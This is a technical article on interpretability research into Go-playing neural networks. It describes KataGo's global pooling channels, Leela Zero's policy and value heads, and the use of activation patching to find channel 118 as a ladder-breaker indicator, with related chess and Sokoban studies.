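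Although $\beta_n$ is the same at every point, it can favour some moves over others because it is added before the ReLU. Adding it directly to the move scores would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose $p_n$ is −0.2 at points where a move would threaten something and −1 everywhere else. When $\beta_n$ is 0, the ReLU turns all these values into 0, so the channel has no effect. If a ko raises $\beta_n$ to 1, the values become 0.8 at the threatening points and 0 everywhere else, so the channel can raise the scores of the ko threats alone.

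The maximum and the mean are useful for detecting different things. The maximum can reveal a single ko, but a single ko hardly changes the mean. A channel that marks territory has a maximum of 1 whether it covers 100 points or 200, while its mean doubles from 0.28 to 0.55. If all the values are 0 or 1, the standard deviation can be calculated from the mean, which may be why Wu later found that he could drop the standard deviation without any noticeable loss in accuracy.

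### Why these channels suit activation maps

Wu had only 16 pooled channels and described all of them, whereas anyone inspecting a large network has to choose a few. His list therefore isn't limited to the channels that made sense.

Pooling also removes the need to choose between ranking positions by a channel's maximum and by its mean, which gave different lists for the capture detector. This network computes both, and its later layers receive only the channel's three pooled numbers. Shifting the whole pattern by one point would leave the maximum and the mean almost unchanged, so the exact location of a bright point matters less than how much of what the channel detects is on the board.

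There is also some reason to expect single channels to have a meaning. If the network pooled only means, with no ReLU before the pooling, one could replace the 16 channels with 16 mixtures of them and undo the mixing in the matrix without changing the output, so no individual channel would be special. The ReLU and the maximum prevent this because they act on each channel separately. A channel could still respond to several unrelated patterns.

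### Wu's reading of the 16 channels

Wu drew the channels just before the pooling step in various positions and found that he could interpret most of them.

| Number of channels | Where they are active | Use that Wu suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near a stone of either colour | Game phase |
| 1 | Within a wide radius of any stone | Game phase, especially the very early opening |
| 1 | Away from strong or settled groups | Game phase |
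| 1 | Near unfinished borders of territory, with negative values in settled territory | Game phase |
| 5 | Near the last move or the one before it, each in a different way | Unknown |
| 1 | On any ko that is worth something | Whether to play ko threats |
| 4 | Where a move is urgent, for example near weak groups or in contact fights | How much is at stake, and whether to play elsewhere |
| 1 | In regions that the player to move controls | Whether to play safe or take risks |
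| 1 | In regions that the opponent controls | Whether to play safe or take risks |

(The negative values of the border channel are puzzling, because an ordinary ReLU would have removed them. Wu may have drawn this channel before the ReLU.)

The game-phase channels are easier to interpret after pooling. A single point being near a stone means little, but the share of such points rises as the board fills up. The wide-radius channel covers most of the board after relatively few moves, so its mean changes mainly at the very start of the game.

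The last two channels could show who is ahead. If they mark 190 and 171 of the board's 361 points, their means differ by 19/361, or about 0.053, which corresponds to a 19-point lead before komi. The matrix can calculate this difference with a weight of +1 for one mean and −1 for the other.

The main gap in the interpretation is the five channels that activate near the last moves. Wu could see that they differed but found the differences hard to understand, and he didn't know why the network would pool them. Pooling discards the location of the last move, so perhaps these channels measure what kind of move it was, for example whether it threatens something nearby.

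Another of Wu's experiments fits this guess. In one position, a later network suggested an unnecessary reply to a slow move in the lower left. When Wu set the input planes for recent moves to zero, the network suggested more urgent moves at the top instead. Information about recent moves therefore affects whether the network replies locally or plays elsewhere. But Wu changed the input, not the five channels, so the channels may not have been involved.

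### The ko, territory and border maps

Wu's map of the ko channel shows a position in which one player has just taken a ko. The ko is bright green, and checkerboard-like patterns cover the rest of the board. He thinks these patterns may reflect the shapes the channel is sensitive to. This is plausible, because the stones around a ko touch diagonally.

A background much weaker than the ko doesn't affect the maximum, but it could still dominate the mean. For example, 200 points with a value of 0.02 add up to 4, compared with 1 for a ko marked at full strength. The map alone doesn't show whether the network relies on the maximum or the mean.

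Wu's later maps come from larger networks with a different activation function, the parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned number $a$ instead of replacing them with zero. In most layers $a$ became negative during training, averaging between about −0.15 and −0.40. That makes their activation maps ambiguous. With $a=-0.3$, inputs of 0.3 and −1 both give 0.3, so a bright point can mean that the filter's sum was either slightly positive or strongly negative. The exception was the layer before the pooling, where $a$ averaged +0.30. When $a$ is positive, a brighter point always means a higher sum.

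One of the later maps roughly detects territory. Wu could tell from it that the network treated a white group in the upper right as dead, meaning its owner can't save it from capture. Another map marks unfinished borders in the endgame, much like one of the original 16 channels.

The network was trained only to predict the next human move and never received the score, the winner or the owner of any point. It presumably developed the territory map because knowing territory helps to predict moves. Players rarely add stones inside settled territory, and a player who is ahead tends to avoid risks.

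Wu thinks this partly explains why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from using one network for both move prediction and evaluation. Learning to predict moves already produces a feature that a basic evaluation needs.

Wu's evidence that the channel tracks territory is a few pictures. A map of places where nobody is likely to play soon would look fairly similar, except that it wouldn't distinguish the two sides. Comparing the channel with the final owner of each point in thousands of finished games would show how closely it tracks territory.

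### What the evidence supports

Wu also checked whether the network's moves fit his interpretation. The network suggested a distant ko threat in the position with the ko, but not in the one without it. He also saw more generally that after the capture of an important ko, the network suggested threats all over the board, some too far away for the convolutions to reach easily. Information about the ko evidently crosses the board, and pooling is the obvious way for it to do so, although Wu had also experimented with special blocks for ladders that pass information along diagonals.

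This doesn't show that the ko channel carries the information, because taking a ko is also a last move and one or more of the five unexplained channels could be responsible. Activation patching, which replaces chosen activations with those from another input, would be an easy way to test this. The test would copy the ko channel's three pooled numbers from the position without the ko into the position with it, leaving the other 45 unchanged. If the ko threats disappeared, that would show that the network depends on this channel for them.

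Wu tested the pooling structure as a whole by training a larger network, with about 3 million weights, without pooling in its policy head. Its loss was about 0.04 nats worse over the first several million training steps. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the move the human played, so an increase of 0.04 lowers a typical $p$ by about 4%. Wu guessed that the difference would still be at least 0.01 nats at the end of training, but he didn't run the test that long. The result shows that pooling helped, but it isn't evidence that the labels given to the 16 channels are correct.

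Wu later compared the playing strength of three networks trained on games by Leela Zero and another program, ELF. With 100 search steps per move, the network with pooling rated 53 and 72 Elo points above the two without it. This is weak evidence that pooling helps, because in a different experiment two networks with identical training ended up 74 points apart by chance. Wu concluded that comparisons of this kind need many training runs.

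The labels are one person's interpretation. In an interview published by NetEase, Wu said that he was about amateur 3 dan in the American Go Association's ranking, a strong amateur level, and that he first trained a neural network around 2017. He knew what the pooling was for when he looked at the maps. He didn't count the positions in which a label failed, and a label such as "urgent" is loose enough to fit many different maps. The ko label is more specific because it applies only if the ko is worth something, so testing it would require both worthless and valuable kos.

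A blind test would have been fairly easy to run. Another player could match unlabelled maps of the 16 channels to Wu's labels. If swaps within the five last-move labels or within the four urgency labels count as correct, random matching would get three right on average. A score of 12 would be good evidence that other players can see what the labels describe.

Territory and border channels appeared again in later networks, which is some evidence that they weren't an accident of one training run. But Wu chose the pictures of those later channels himself.

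### What KataGo kept

Wu soon found that pooling also helped in the middle of the network. Adding it to two of the 12 residual blocks lowered the loss by 0.02 nats, and the gain was still there after about 60 million training steps. His explanation is that in the policy head, information about the whole board can only strengthen or weaken sets of moves that the network has already computed, while in an earlier block it can change how later layers process shapes and tactics.

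In KataGo, Wu put pooling after the first convolution of two or three residual blocks and of the policy head, and used a modified form in the value head. Outside the value head, the pooling keeps the mean and the maximum but replaces the standard deviation with a rescaled mean, $\mu_k(B-14)/10$, where $B$ is the width of the board. This lets one network adjust its totals for boards from 9×9 to 19×19. On a 19×19 board the factor is always 0.5, so the rescaled mean adds no information.

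The value head replaces the maximum with another rescaled mean. It therefore receives only totals, which suit territory better than a single ko.

In KataGo's self-play training, a run with pooling reached 1329 Elo, while a run without it reached 1153. With a 176-point difference, the stronger network would win about 73% of games. Wu estimates that training without pooling takes 1.60 times as long. These results are for convolutional networks, but according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, the company's analysis service has already switched to KataGo's strongest transformer.

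A territory channel would be less surprising in KataGo than in the 2017 network, because KataGo is trained to predict the final owner of every point. The pooled channels in KataGo's residual blocks are harder to interpret than Wu's original 16 because their pooled values affect all the later layers, so one channel's influence on a move may pass through several more blocks before it reaches the policy head.

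## Leela Zero's channels for good moves, passing and the winner

Haoxing Du studied the largest Leela Zero network in 2023 for *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*. Unlike Wu, Du couldn't look at every channel, and found some of the most readable ones by starting from the output. The network's two output heads are simple enough that their weights show which channels they use and what for.

### A large network with small heads

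The network has 18 input planes, 40 residual blocks of 256 channels and about 47 million parameters. Nearly all the parameters are in the blocks, whose 80 convolutions have 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights each, or 47.2 million in total. The heads have about 355,000 parameters, less than 1% of the network's total.

The policy head first condenses the last block's 256 channels into two maps, $f_0$ and $f_1$. Write $y_k(p)$ for the value of channel $k$ at point $p$ after the last block. Leaving out constants, a rescaling step and a ReLU, the head computes

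$$f_m(p)=\sum_k v_{mk}\,y_k(p),\qquad s_q=\sum_{m=0}^{1}\sum_p M_{qm}(p)\,f_m(p)$$

The first step has 2 × 256 = 512 weights. The second step turns the 722 numbers in the two maps into a score, or logit, $s_q$ for each of the 362 moves. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities by dividing each $e^{s_q}$ by their sum over all moves.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, a technique from research on language models, feeds activations from partway through a network to the final layers to see what the network would output if it stopped there. Du fed Leela Zero's activations after each block directly to the policy head. This is equivalent to switching off the later blocks so that they add nothing to their input. The final ReLU in each of those blocks would make no difference, because the activations have already passed through one and can't be negative.

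The board was already visible in the result after the first block. On the two boards Du shows, the highest-scoring points after the eleventh block were roughly the most likely moves in the final policy. But the results were very noisy, and only about the last nine blocks gave something very similar to the real output.

Du measured this similarity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If $P_n$ is the policy after block $n$, one form of it is

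$$D(P_{40}\,\|\,P_n)=\sum_q P_{40}(q)\,\ln\frac{P_{40}(q)}{P_n(q)}$$

For example, suppose the final policy gives the only two moves 80% and 20%. An intermediate policy of 50% and 50% has a divergence of 0.19, while one of 20% and 80% has a divergence of 0.83. Du averaged the divergence at each block over 50 random boards from real games.

### Channels that persist and channels that reset

The policy head was trained on the last block's output. If earlier blocks had stored the same information in different channels or at different board points, applying the head to their output would have produced nonsense. The lens's sensible output is therefore evidence that information about a point mostly stays at that point and in the same channel from block to block. Du calls this a preferred basis.

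This evidence is strongest for channels with large weights in the policy head. A channel with weights near zero there could change its meaning at any block without much effect on the lens. Du also looked at the activations of many channels on many boards. Some channels preserve the positions of one player's stones through the entire network. Most keep the same kind of information for many blocks at a time, but some reset partway through and take on a new role.

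The ReLU at the end of each block makes it easy to reset a channel. If a channel has a value of 3 at one point and 0.5 at another, a block can add −10 to both, and the ReLU turns the results into 0. A later block can then use the channel for something else. Without the ReLU, the block would have to add exactly −3 and −0.5. A label such as "channel 50 marks the opponent's stones" should therefore include the range of blocks in which someone has checked it.

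### Finding channels 166 and 24

Du first drew the maps $f_0$ and $f_1$ for one position. Both looked like the final policy, though on different scales, and $f_0$ was one row too low. The weights $M$ explained why. Plotted as a grid, they looked like two identity matrices side by side, so each move's score is little more than a copy of one number from each map:

$$s_p\approx\alpha\,f_0(p_\downarrow)+\beta\,f_1(p)$$

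where $p_\downarrow$ is the point directly below $p$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are scaling factors. This copying needs only about 700 of the 260,642 weights that lead to the 361 board moves. Du took it as one sign that the network doesn't use its parameters efficiently.

The two maps are sums of the channels, weighted by the 512 weights $v$. Channel 24 has the largest positive weight in $f_0$, and channel 166 has the largest in $f_1$. After the last block, both channels highlight the best moves, and channel 24 has the same one-row shift as $f_0$. The channels with negative weights mark illegal moves.

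The weights show that a higher value of channel 166 at a point raises the score for playing there. This would be hard to learn from the channel's top-activating positions, where a player who saw bright empty points might have labelled them good moves, large moves or just legal moves. A channel's contribution also depends on its activation, so a channel with half the weight and three times the activation would contribute more. The weights are a direct guide only to the last block, because activations from earlier blocks pass through further blocks before they reach the head.

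Du followed channel 166 back through the network to see how early it resembles the policy. After the first block it is active only on empty points, the only places where a move is possible. Du then treated its values as move scores and calculated their divergence from the final policy at each block, again on 50 boards. The values need a scaling factor because their size affects the probabilities. Two moves with values of 1 and 2 get probabilities of 27% and 73%, but tripling both values changes this to 5% and 95%. Du chose the factor that gave the lowest divergence at each block. To check that this fitting alone didn't produce the result, Du did the same with the average activation across all channels. Comparing channel 166 with every other channel separately would have been a harder test, because averaging many different patterns may blur them.

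### The top row and passing

Unlike every other move, a pass has no point on the board where the network can keep its score. The weights for the pass score indicate that the network mainly uses the top row of $f_0$. Du concluded that the map's contents are one row lower so that stones on the top line don't interfere.

A convolution can produce such a shift with a filter whose only nonzero weight is a 1 on the point above, which copies everything one row down. The top row then contains only zeros from the padding and is free for other uses, while the bottom row of the board is lost. Du did find an extra row at the top of $f_0$ and no bottom row, so the scores for moves on the bottom edge must come from $f_1$ alone.

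The network also needs a way to write values only in the top row. A filter could do this with a bias of +1 and a weight of −1 on the point above in both colour planes. One of these planes is always full of ones, so the filter gives 1 − 1 = 0 at every point that has another above it, and 1 in the top row. Leela Zero may do it quite differently. Du didn't trace how the network evaluates a pass or how the result reaches the edge, and was puzzled that it doesn't use the corners, where stones are even rarer. A reader of the post suggested giving such networks space outside the board for this kind of information.

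The pass score also depends weakly on $f_1$, and the third row from the bottom has more influence than any other part of that map. Because $f_1$ resembles the policy, this led to the prediction that a position whose best moves are on that row should have a higher pass probability than the same position rotated.

Du constructed an artificial position of this kind and compared four orientations. They are equivalent to a Go player, and the network's preferences among the board moves were essentially the same in all four. But the pass probability was two to three times as high in the orientation Du had chosen in advance. For an unlikely move, this corresponds to a score increase of between ln 2 and ln 3 (about 0.7 to 1.1).

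Du's test was stricter than any applied to Wu's labels. Du derived the prediction from the weights, the stones were arranged the same way each time, and the rules of Go give no reason to expect a difference. However, the test used only one artificial position, and even a threefold increase in the probability of passing hardly affects play if passing remains very unlikely.

### Checkerboards and the winner

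The value head first mixes the same 256 channels into a single map, which Du calls the value board. One layer turns this map into 256 numbers. The last layer takes a weighted sum of those and applies tanh, which compresses the result to between −1 and +1. In one of Du's example positions, the output was −0.938 with White to play, which corresponds to a 3% chance of winning.

Only 55 of the 256 numbers matter. Six of them raise the value and 49 lower it, while the weights of the other 201 are all below one ten-millionth. Each of the six depends on the value board through a checkerboard-like pattern of weights. So does each of the 49, but with the pattern moved one column to the side. In simplified form, with $b(p)$ for the value board,

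$$\text{value}\approx\tanh\Big(\lambda\Big[\sum_{p\in A}b(p)-\sum_{p\in B}b(p)\Big]\Big)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of squares of a checkerboard and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. Whether a bright point on the value board counts for the player to move or for the opponent depends on which set it belongs to, not on whose stone is there.

Ranking positions by a channel's maximum or mean can miss such a pattern. Suppose the value board is 1 on all of $A$ and 0 on all of $B$ in one position, and the reverse in another. $A$ has 181 points and $B$ has 180, so the difference in the formula is +181 in the first position and −180 in the second, which means one is completely won and the other completely lost. But both positions have a maximum of 1 and a mean of about 0.50. Small pictures of the two value boards would also look almost identical.

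A viewer could also reasonably dismiss a checkerboard as noise, because convolutional networks that generate images often produce such patterns by accident. Researchers who synthesise inputs to excite a channel use techniques to suppress them. In 2016 Odena and colleagues traced the patterns to strided convolutions, which move their window more than one point at a time. Leela Zero has no strided convolutions. It also has no pooling layers, which some studies had linked to similar patterns. Du knew of no earlier example in a network without either, and couldn't explain how the pattern arises.

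Du often saw checkerboards in Leela Zero's activation maps and believes that the value head accounts for them. The head's weights are solid evidence for the final step, but applying this explanation to earlier blocks is an extrapolation. No individual channel stands out as clearly as 24 and 166 do in the policy head, because the contributions to the value board are spread over many channels. One could test a channel by moving its contents one column sideways just before the value head. If its checkerboard carries the estimate of the winner, its contribution should change sign. (Du did use a causal test, activation patching, for ladders, where channel 118 had by far the largest effect.)

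Wu's map of the ko channel had a similar background. This explanation doesn't directly apply to his network, which had no value head, but it is a reason not to dismiss the background as meaningless.

### Correcting for offsets

A bright point in an activation map can therefore represent something other than the stones beneath it. In channel 24 it represents the move one row higher, and a bright point on the edge may represent something about the whole board. Du often saw channels that light up along the other edges too and suspected that some relate to the value, but had no specific explanation.

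A simple shift is fairly easy to detect. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found shifted channels in a convolutional network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They described each square with 17 features, such as whether it holds an empty target or whether a box will later move left from it. They then fitted each channel as a weighted sum of these features at 25 offsets, moving the features by up to two squares along each axis. They checked the best-fitting offsets by eye and found them right for all 96 channels. The pictures in their paper show the channels after this correction.

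In the aligned pictures, 59 of the channels mark the routes that the boxes or the player will take. Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by erasing what the channels had retained from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 route channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels isn't the main reason for the difference.

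An offset can also be part of the computation. In the Sokoban network, one channel for the player's downward moves copies a channel for downward pushes of a box, but one square higher, because the player has to stand above a box to push it down. For Leela Zero, fitting channel 24 to the final move probabilities in this way would presumably give an offset of one row. The fit wouldn't explain the top row or the checkerboards, because neither is a shifted picture of something on the board.

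### The logit lens on chess networks

Later work on chess suggests some caution about reading intermediate maps as early versions of the final move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens on a 15-layer transformer from Leela Chess Zero, the chess counterpart of Leela Zero. They point out that Du's version measured only divergence, and they instead had the intermediate policies play one another. When each policy always chose its top move, the Elo rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after the sixth layer, 1117 after the twelfth and 2268 at the end, with more than half of the improvement in the last three layers.

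Sandmann and colleagues also collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 87.3% of these "forgotten puzzles" the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. They suspected that the late layers favour safe play too strongly, so they altered the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original had missed but failed on 129 that the original had solved. The preference for safe play is evidently part of the cause, but the experiment doesn't show how the layers implement it.

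If Leela Zero does something similar, a bright point in channel 166 halfway through the network could mark a good move that later blocks reject. Du's average divergence over 50 boards wouldn't reveal this, because it measures distance from the final policy, whether or not that policy is right. Running the lens on Go problems with known solutions would show whether this happens.

The depth at which a move emerges can also vary with the input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-block network that imitates human players and takes a rating as an input. Litman measured how far into the network the score for a fork, here a move that attacks the king and queen together, first exceeded 75% of its final value. With the weights unchanged, this point moved deeper almost without exception as the rating rose from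 700 to 2500. Switching off attention heads, which pass information between squares, supported this result. For knight forks, the average depth of the heads that affected the move increased by 0.88 layers.

The 75% mark is a somewhat unreliable measure, because adding the same number to every move's score changes that percentage without changing any of the probabilities. The agreement with the second method makes the result more convincing. For Leela Zero, plotting the divergence separately for quiet positions and for fights would be useful, since a single average could hide a difference in how early the network settles on a move.

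## Leela Zero's channel 118 and the ladder

In a ladder, one stone on the far side of the board can turn a good move into a serious mistake. Du chose this tactic for a causal experiment on Leela Zero because its rule is simple enough to state exactly. Du found that a single channel carries most of the information about the distant stone. The channel's activation map suggests an obvious label, but a small change to the board rules that label out.

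### The ladder, move by move

xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, a thread on the Life in 19x19 forum, tested Leela Zero on a position where White can start a ladder against a black stone at F4. (Letters stand for columns from the left, skipping I, and numbers for rows from the bottom.) White already has stones at E4 and F3, next to the black stone, and at E5.

| Move | Liberties of Black's chain afterwards |
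|---|---|
| White G4 | F5 |
| Black F5 | F6, G5 |
| White F6 | G5 |
| Black G5 | G6, H5 |
| White H5 | G6 |
| Black G6 | G7, H6 |

Each black move gains the chain a liberty and each white move removes one, so the chain is in atari again after every white move. The pattern repeats every four moves, one row higher and one column further right. At the edge of the board, Black runs out of liberties and White captures the chain. White has to fill the correct liberty each time. For example, if White played G5 instead of F6, Black could extend to F6 and have three liberties.

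In xela's other test position, Black has a ladder breaker at Q16. On move 42, counting White's G4 as move 1, Black plays Q15 and connects to that stone. The chain now has four liberties, so White can't put it in atari. G4 was a mistake because Black can now attack White's stones along the path from both sides.

A breaker can also work from beside the ladder's path. Wu describes the band of points that affects a ladder as six points wide. It contains the two diagonals that the fleeing stones fill, the attacker's diagonal on each side, and one more diagonal beyond each of those. A lone black stone at P16 would also work, because it helps Black capture the white stone at Q16 later in the chase. A stone one point further left, at O16, would have no effect.

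This is difficult for local filters because the stones around F4 look the same whether or not Q16 is occupied. Q16 is 12 steps from G4, so a unit at G4 needs at least six residual blocks to depend on it. By the formula $R(n)=1+2n$, the unit's reach is 11 steps after five blocks and 13 after six. The network must also respond only to stones in a narrow band, which runs in a different direction for each orientation of the ladder.

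The network could do this by passing the information along the diagonal, using a shift filter like the one in the previous section but with its weight on the upper-right neighbour. After enough layers, a mark for a stone at the top right arrives near the start of the ladder. This filter doesn't work for a ladder running towards the top left, so the network needs a separate filter for each direction.

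### Leela Zero's ladder reading at different sizes

xela ran seven Leela Zero networks on both positions and recorded the probability that the policy head gave to G4.

| Network | Blocks | Ladder works | Ladder is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

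Only the 40-block network clearly distinguishes the two positions without search. Limited reach across the board could explain why the five-block networks don't, but a ten-block network already reaches 21 steps, more than the width of the board.

Search didn't always correct the policy. With 2,000 search steps per position, the three smallest networks read far enough to reject the broken ladder, but those with 10, 15 and 20 blocks still chose G4. xela thought the larger networks' policies were sharp enough to cut the reading short but not good enough to detect the ladder breaker. Network 116 stopped partway along the ladder, at a position it still rated 79% for White.

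The two positions differ in three corners, so the 40-block network may have responded to something other than the ladder breaker. Another player in the thread, Uberdude, suggested moving the distant stones left one point at a time to see whether the network's output changes when they stop breaking the ladder, and how sharply.

A later example from the thread shows that a good result on one position doesn't guarantee correct reading in general. After White started the working ladder, ez4u added a black breaker at P15 and had network 266 search for White's reply. The search favored a local move that didn't repair the ladder, and in 1.3 million steps it explored Black's escape at F5 only three times. Once ez4u played F5 on the board, the search found the problem within 2,000 steps.

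### Du's matched boards

Du used 50 pairs of generated boards, each with the start of a ladder. The boards in a pair are the same except that one has a breaker. The positions of the ladder and the breaker vary between pairs, but Black is always the attacker and has the next move.

For each board, Du recorded the natural logarithm of the probability the policy head gave to continuing the ladder. The mean was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. The breaker makes the move nearly twelve times less likely. These percentages are geometric means, because Du averaged the logarithms. For example, the geometric mean of 80% and 20% is 40%, while their ordinary average is 50%.

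### Activation patching

The difference shows that the network responds to the breaker, but not which channels are involved. To find them, Du used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. Its other names include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes it as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a chosen intermediate variable.

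For one channel and one pair of boards, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the board with the breaker and save the channel's 361 values after each block of interest.
2. Run the board without the breaker, but overwrite the channel with the saved values after each of those blocks.
3. Let the remaining calculation continue as usual and record the log probability of the ladder move.

The stones in the second run are still those of a working ladder, so any change in the output must come from the copied values. Du expressed the change as a share of the breaker's full effect:

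$$S=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}}-\ell_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the log probability of the ladder move. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect. A score of 100% means that it lowered the move's probability as much as a real breaker would.

The difference between the two boards determines what such an experiment can find. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) explains that if the boards are very different, many parts of the network will have different activations and patching won't isolate the mechanism of interest. That study used altered chess positions that strongly affected the main network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. Du's pairs are simpler because they differ only in the breaker.

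### One channel with most of the effect

Patching channel 118 after the first five blocks, which Du numbers 0 to 4, gave a score of 79.9%. This replaces 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers, or one in 256 of the values those blocks output. The next-highest channel, 244, scored 15.7%.

The score can be converted back into a probability:

$$\ell_{\text{patched}}=-0.925+0.799\times(-3.375+0.925)\approx-2.88,\qquad e^{-2.88}\approx0.056$$

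The patch therefore lowers the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%, although there is no breaker on the board. For channel 244, the same calculation gives a log probability of −1.31, or about 27%.

If Du had measured the effect in probabilities, channel 118 would have scored (39.7 − 5.6)/(39.7 − 3.4), or about 94%, and channel 244 about 35%. Channel 118 comes first either way, but its score of 79.9% depends on using logarithms. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of language models, lists the metric among the choices that affect patching results, along with the contrast and the size of the part being patched. Du replaced the channel over the whole board and in five blocks at once, so the score doesn't show which individual units matter. Patching only the points along the ladder's path would be a natural next step.

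The direction of the patch also matters. Copying breaker activations into the board without a breaker tests whether channel 118 can make the network treat a working ladder as broken. The opposite patch would test whether the network can still recognise a real breaker when channel 118 shows no sign of it. A low score in that direction would mean that other channels carry enough of the information on their own.

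Channel 118 couldn't have been found from the policy head's weights, the method used for channels 24 and 166 in the previous section. Du used path patching to separate each block's direct effect on the output from its effect through later blocks. Path patching replaces only what one part of the network passes along a chosen route. Blocks before block 10 had almost no direct effect. The first five blocks had a large effect through later blocks, which fits the idea that they compute features for the rest of the network to use.

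The information also appears about as early as the architecture allows. In Du's example, a breaker needs at least four blocks to affect a unit at the ladder move, and channel 118's maps for the two boards are very different by block 4. More distant breakers need more blocks. The one at Q16 in xela's position couldn't affect a unit at G4 until the sixth block.

### Testing the label with minimal changes

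Du tested whether channel 118 detects ladders by moving one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder. The policy changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. Someone who saw the channel's maps next to boards with ladders would probably call it a ladder detector, and in a collection of only ladders, even its top-activating positions would support that label.

Suppose the starting position contains a working ladder. Two small changes are enough to separate three possible labels:

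| Change to the board | "Start of a ladder" | "Working ladder" | "Defender's stone on the path" | Channel 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a breaker | same | changes | changes | changes greatly |
| Move an attacker's stone so that there is no ladder | changes | changes | same | hardly changes |

Only the third label fits both results, so Du calls the channel a breaker indicator. It carries information about distant stones that matters if there is a ladder, and other channels must detect the ladder. The patching result doesn't contradict this, because every board in the experiment contained a ladder. A high patching score shows that a channel affects the move in those positions, but the channel may not represent the concept used to select them.

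The same method works for any unit with a proposed label. The researcher looks for the smallest board change that makes the proposed label stop applying, and the smallest that makes a rival label stop applying while the proposed one still holds. If the proposed label is right, the unit's value should change only in the first case. For Leela Zero, the researcher also has to make each change in the history planes.

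"Defender's stone on the path" is still a fairly loose label, and Uberdude's proposal would help make it more precise. If the channel tracks ladder breakers, moving the stone in xela's position from P16 to O16 should change the activation a lot, while moving it from O16 to N16 should change it very little. If both moves change the activation by about the same amount, the channel probably responds to nearby stones more generally. Changing the stone's colour would show whether it has to belong to the defender.

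### Limits of the result

Du studied only ladders running from the upper right to the lower left, and Leela Zero uses a separate mechanism for each of the four directions. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver H, working on the same project, found that each of the other three directions seems to have a similar breaker indicator, also early in the network and with a large effect.

The boards also had only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. Du's explanation is that strong players rarely play out a ladder, so long ones hardly occur in the training games. The same cause may explain xela's observation that even when a network gave a low probability to starting an escape from a working ladder, continuing the escape was often its top move later on. xela suspected that in self-play between strong networks, an escape already under way was usually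 started for a good reason.

How the network computes channel 118 is much less clear than what the channel does. Du traced its inputs back and found 154 important combinations of block and channel, with 41, 58, 37 and 18 in blocks 0 to 3, involving 89 different channels. Together they recovered only 31.5% of the breaker's effect, or about 40% of what channel 118 itself accounts for. The breaker information is therefore concentrated in one channel for a few blocks, but the calculations before and after that are spread out. When Du patched each channel in turn, only 13 of the 256 had an effect below 0.1%, and another 91 were between 0.1% and 1%.

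### What networks learn about ladders in training

Wu's experiments with networks trained on human games suggest that the training task matters as much as the filters. A network with three or four residual blocks, trained only to mark chains that a ladder would capture, could detect ladders extending about ten points, close to the furthest such a network can reach. Near that limit, its confidence in a working ladder fell from more than 95% to perhaps 70%.

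To go further, Wu built a block that skews the board so that diagonals become columns, and then calculates a running average along each one:

$$m(p)=\frac{\sum_{q}w(q)\,v(q)}{\sum_{q}w(q)}$$

Here $q$ runs along the diagonal up to the point $p$, and the network computes both the values $v$ and the weights $w$. Wu designed the weights to favour the first stones along the diagonal, since later ones rarely matter. With this block, a network trained on ladder labels solved ladders that extended well beyond the reach of its convolutions.

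A move predictor with the same block didn't learn to read ladders. The block still reduced the loss by about 0.015 nats after 5 million training steps, so the network was using it for something, but Wu didn't know what. The intended purpose of part of a network is therefore not a reliable label for it either.

Wu also trained a single network both to predict moves and to mark chains that couldn't escape capture. It learned captures at the edge and other local tactics, but it predicted long ladders poorly unless he gave move prediction so little weight that the moves got worse. Calculating the ladders with ordinary code and supplying the result as an input was the simplest solution and worked best. Even then, the network sometimes tried to escape from a ladder that the input marked as working.

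He suspected that human games contain too little information about the difference. Strong players usually start only ladders that work and run only from those that don't, so the moves already played give a predictor most of the information it needs. He thought self-play might be different, and the 40-block Leela Zero network partly supports this.

*ELF OpenGo* (2019) shows that self-play doesn't fully solve the problem of ladders. Its developers tested the program throughout training on positions from 100 games with ladders, plus rotated and mirrored copies. Its ladder play improved overall but fluctuated, and it still made mistakes late in training, even with 6,400 search steps instead of 1,600. They suspect that convolutional networks aren't naturally suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead. Wu's ladder-trained networks are evidence against a strict version of this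 claim, since ordinary convolutions learned the task well, within the limits of their reach. Leela Zero's separate indicators for each direction fit the claim more easily, but they would also be expected if the network had learned the general rule four times, once for each direction.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two ten-block networks on a million human games, one with only convolutional residual blocks and one with three transformer blocks among the ten. They then froze both networks and trained an added output head to predict whether a chain could escape from a ladder. On 166,500 test positions, the head was right 59.15% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the mixed one.

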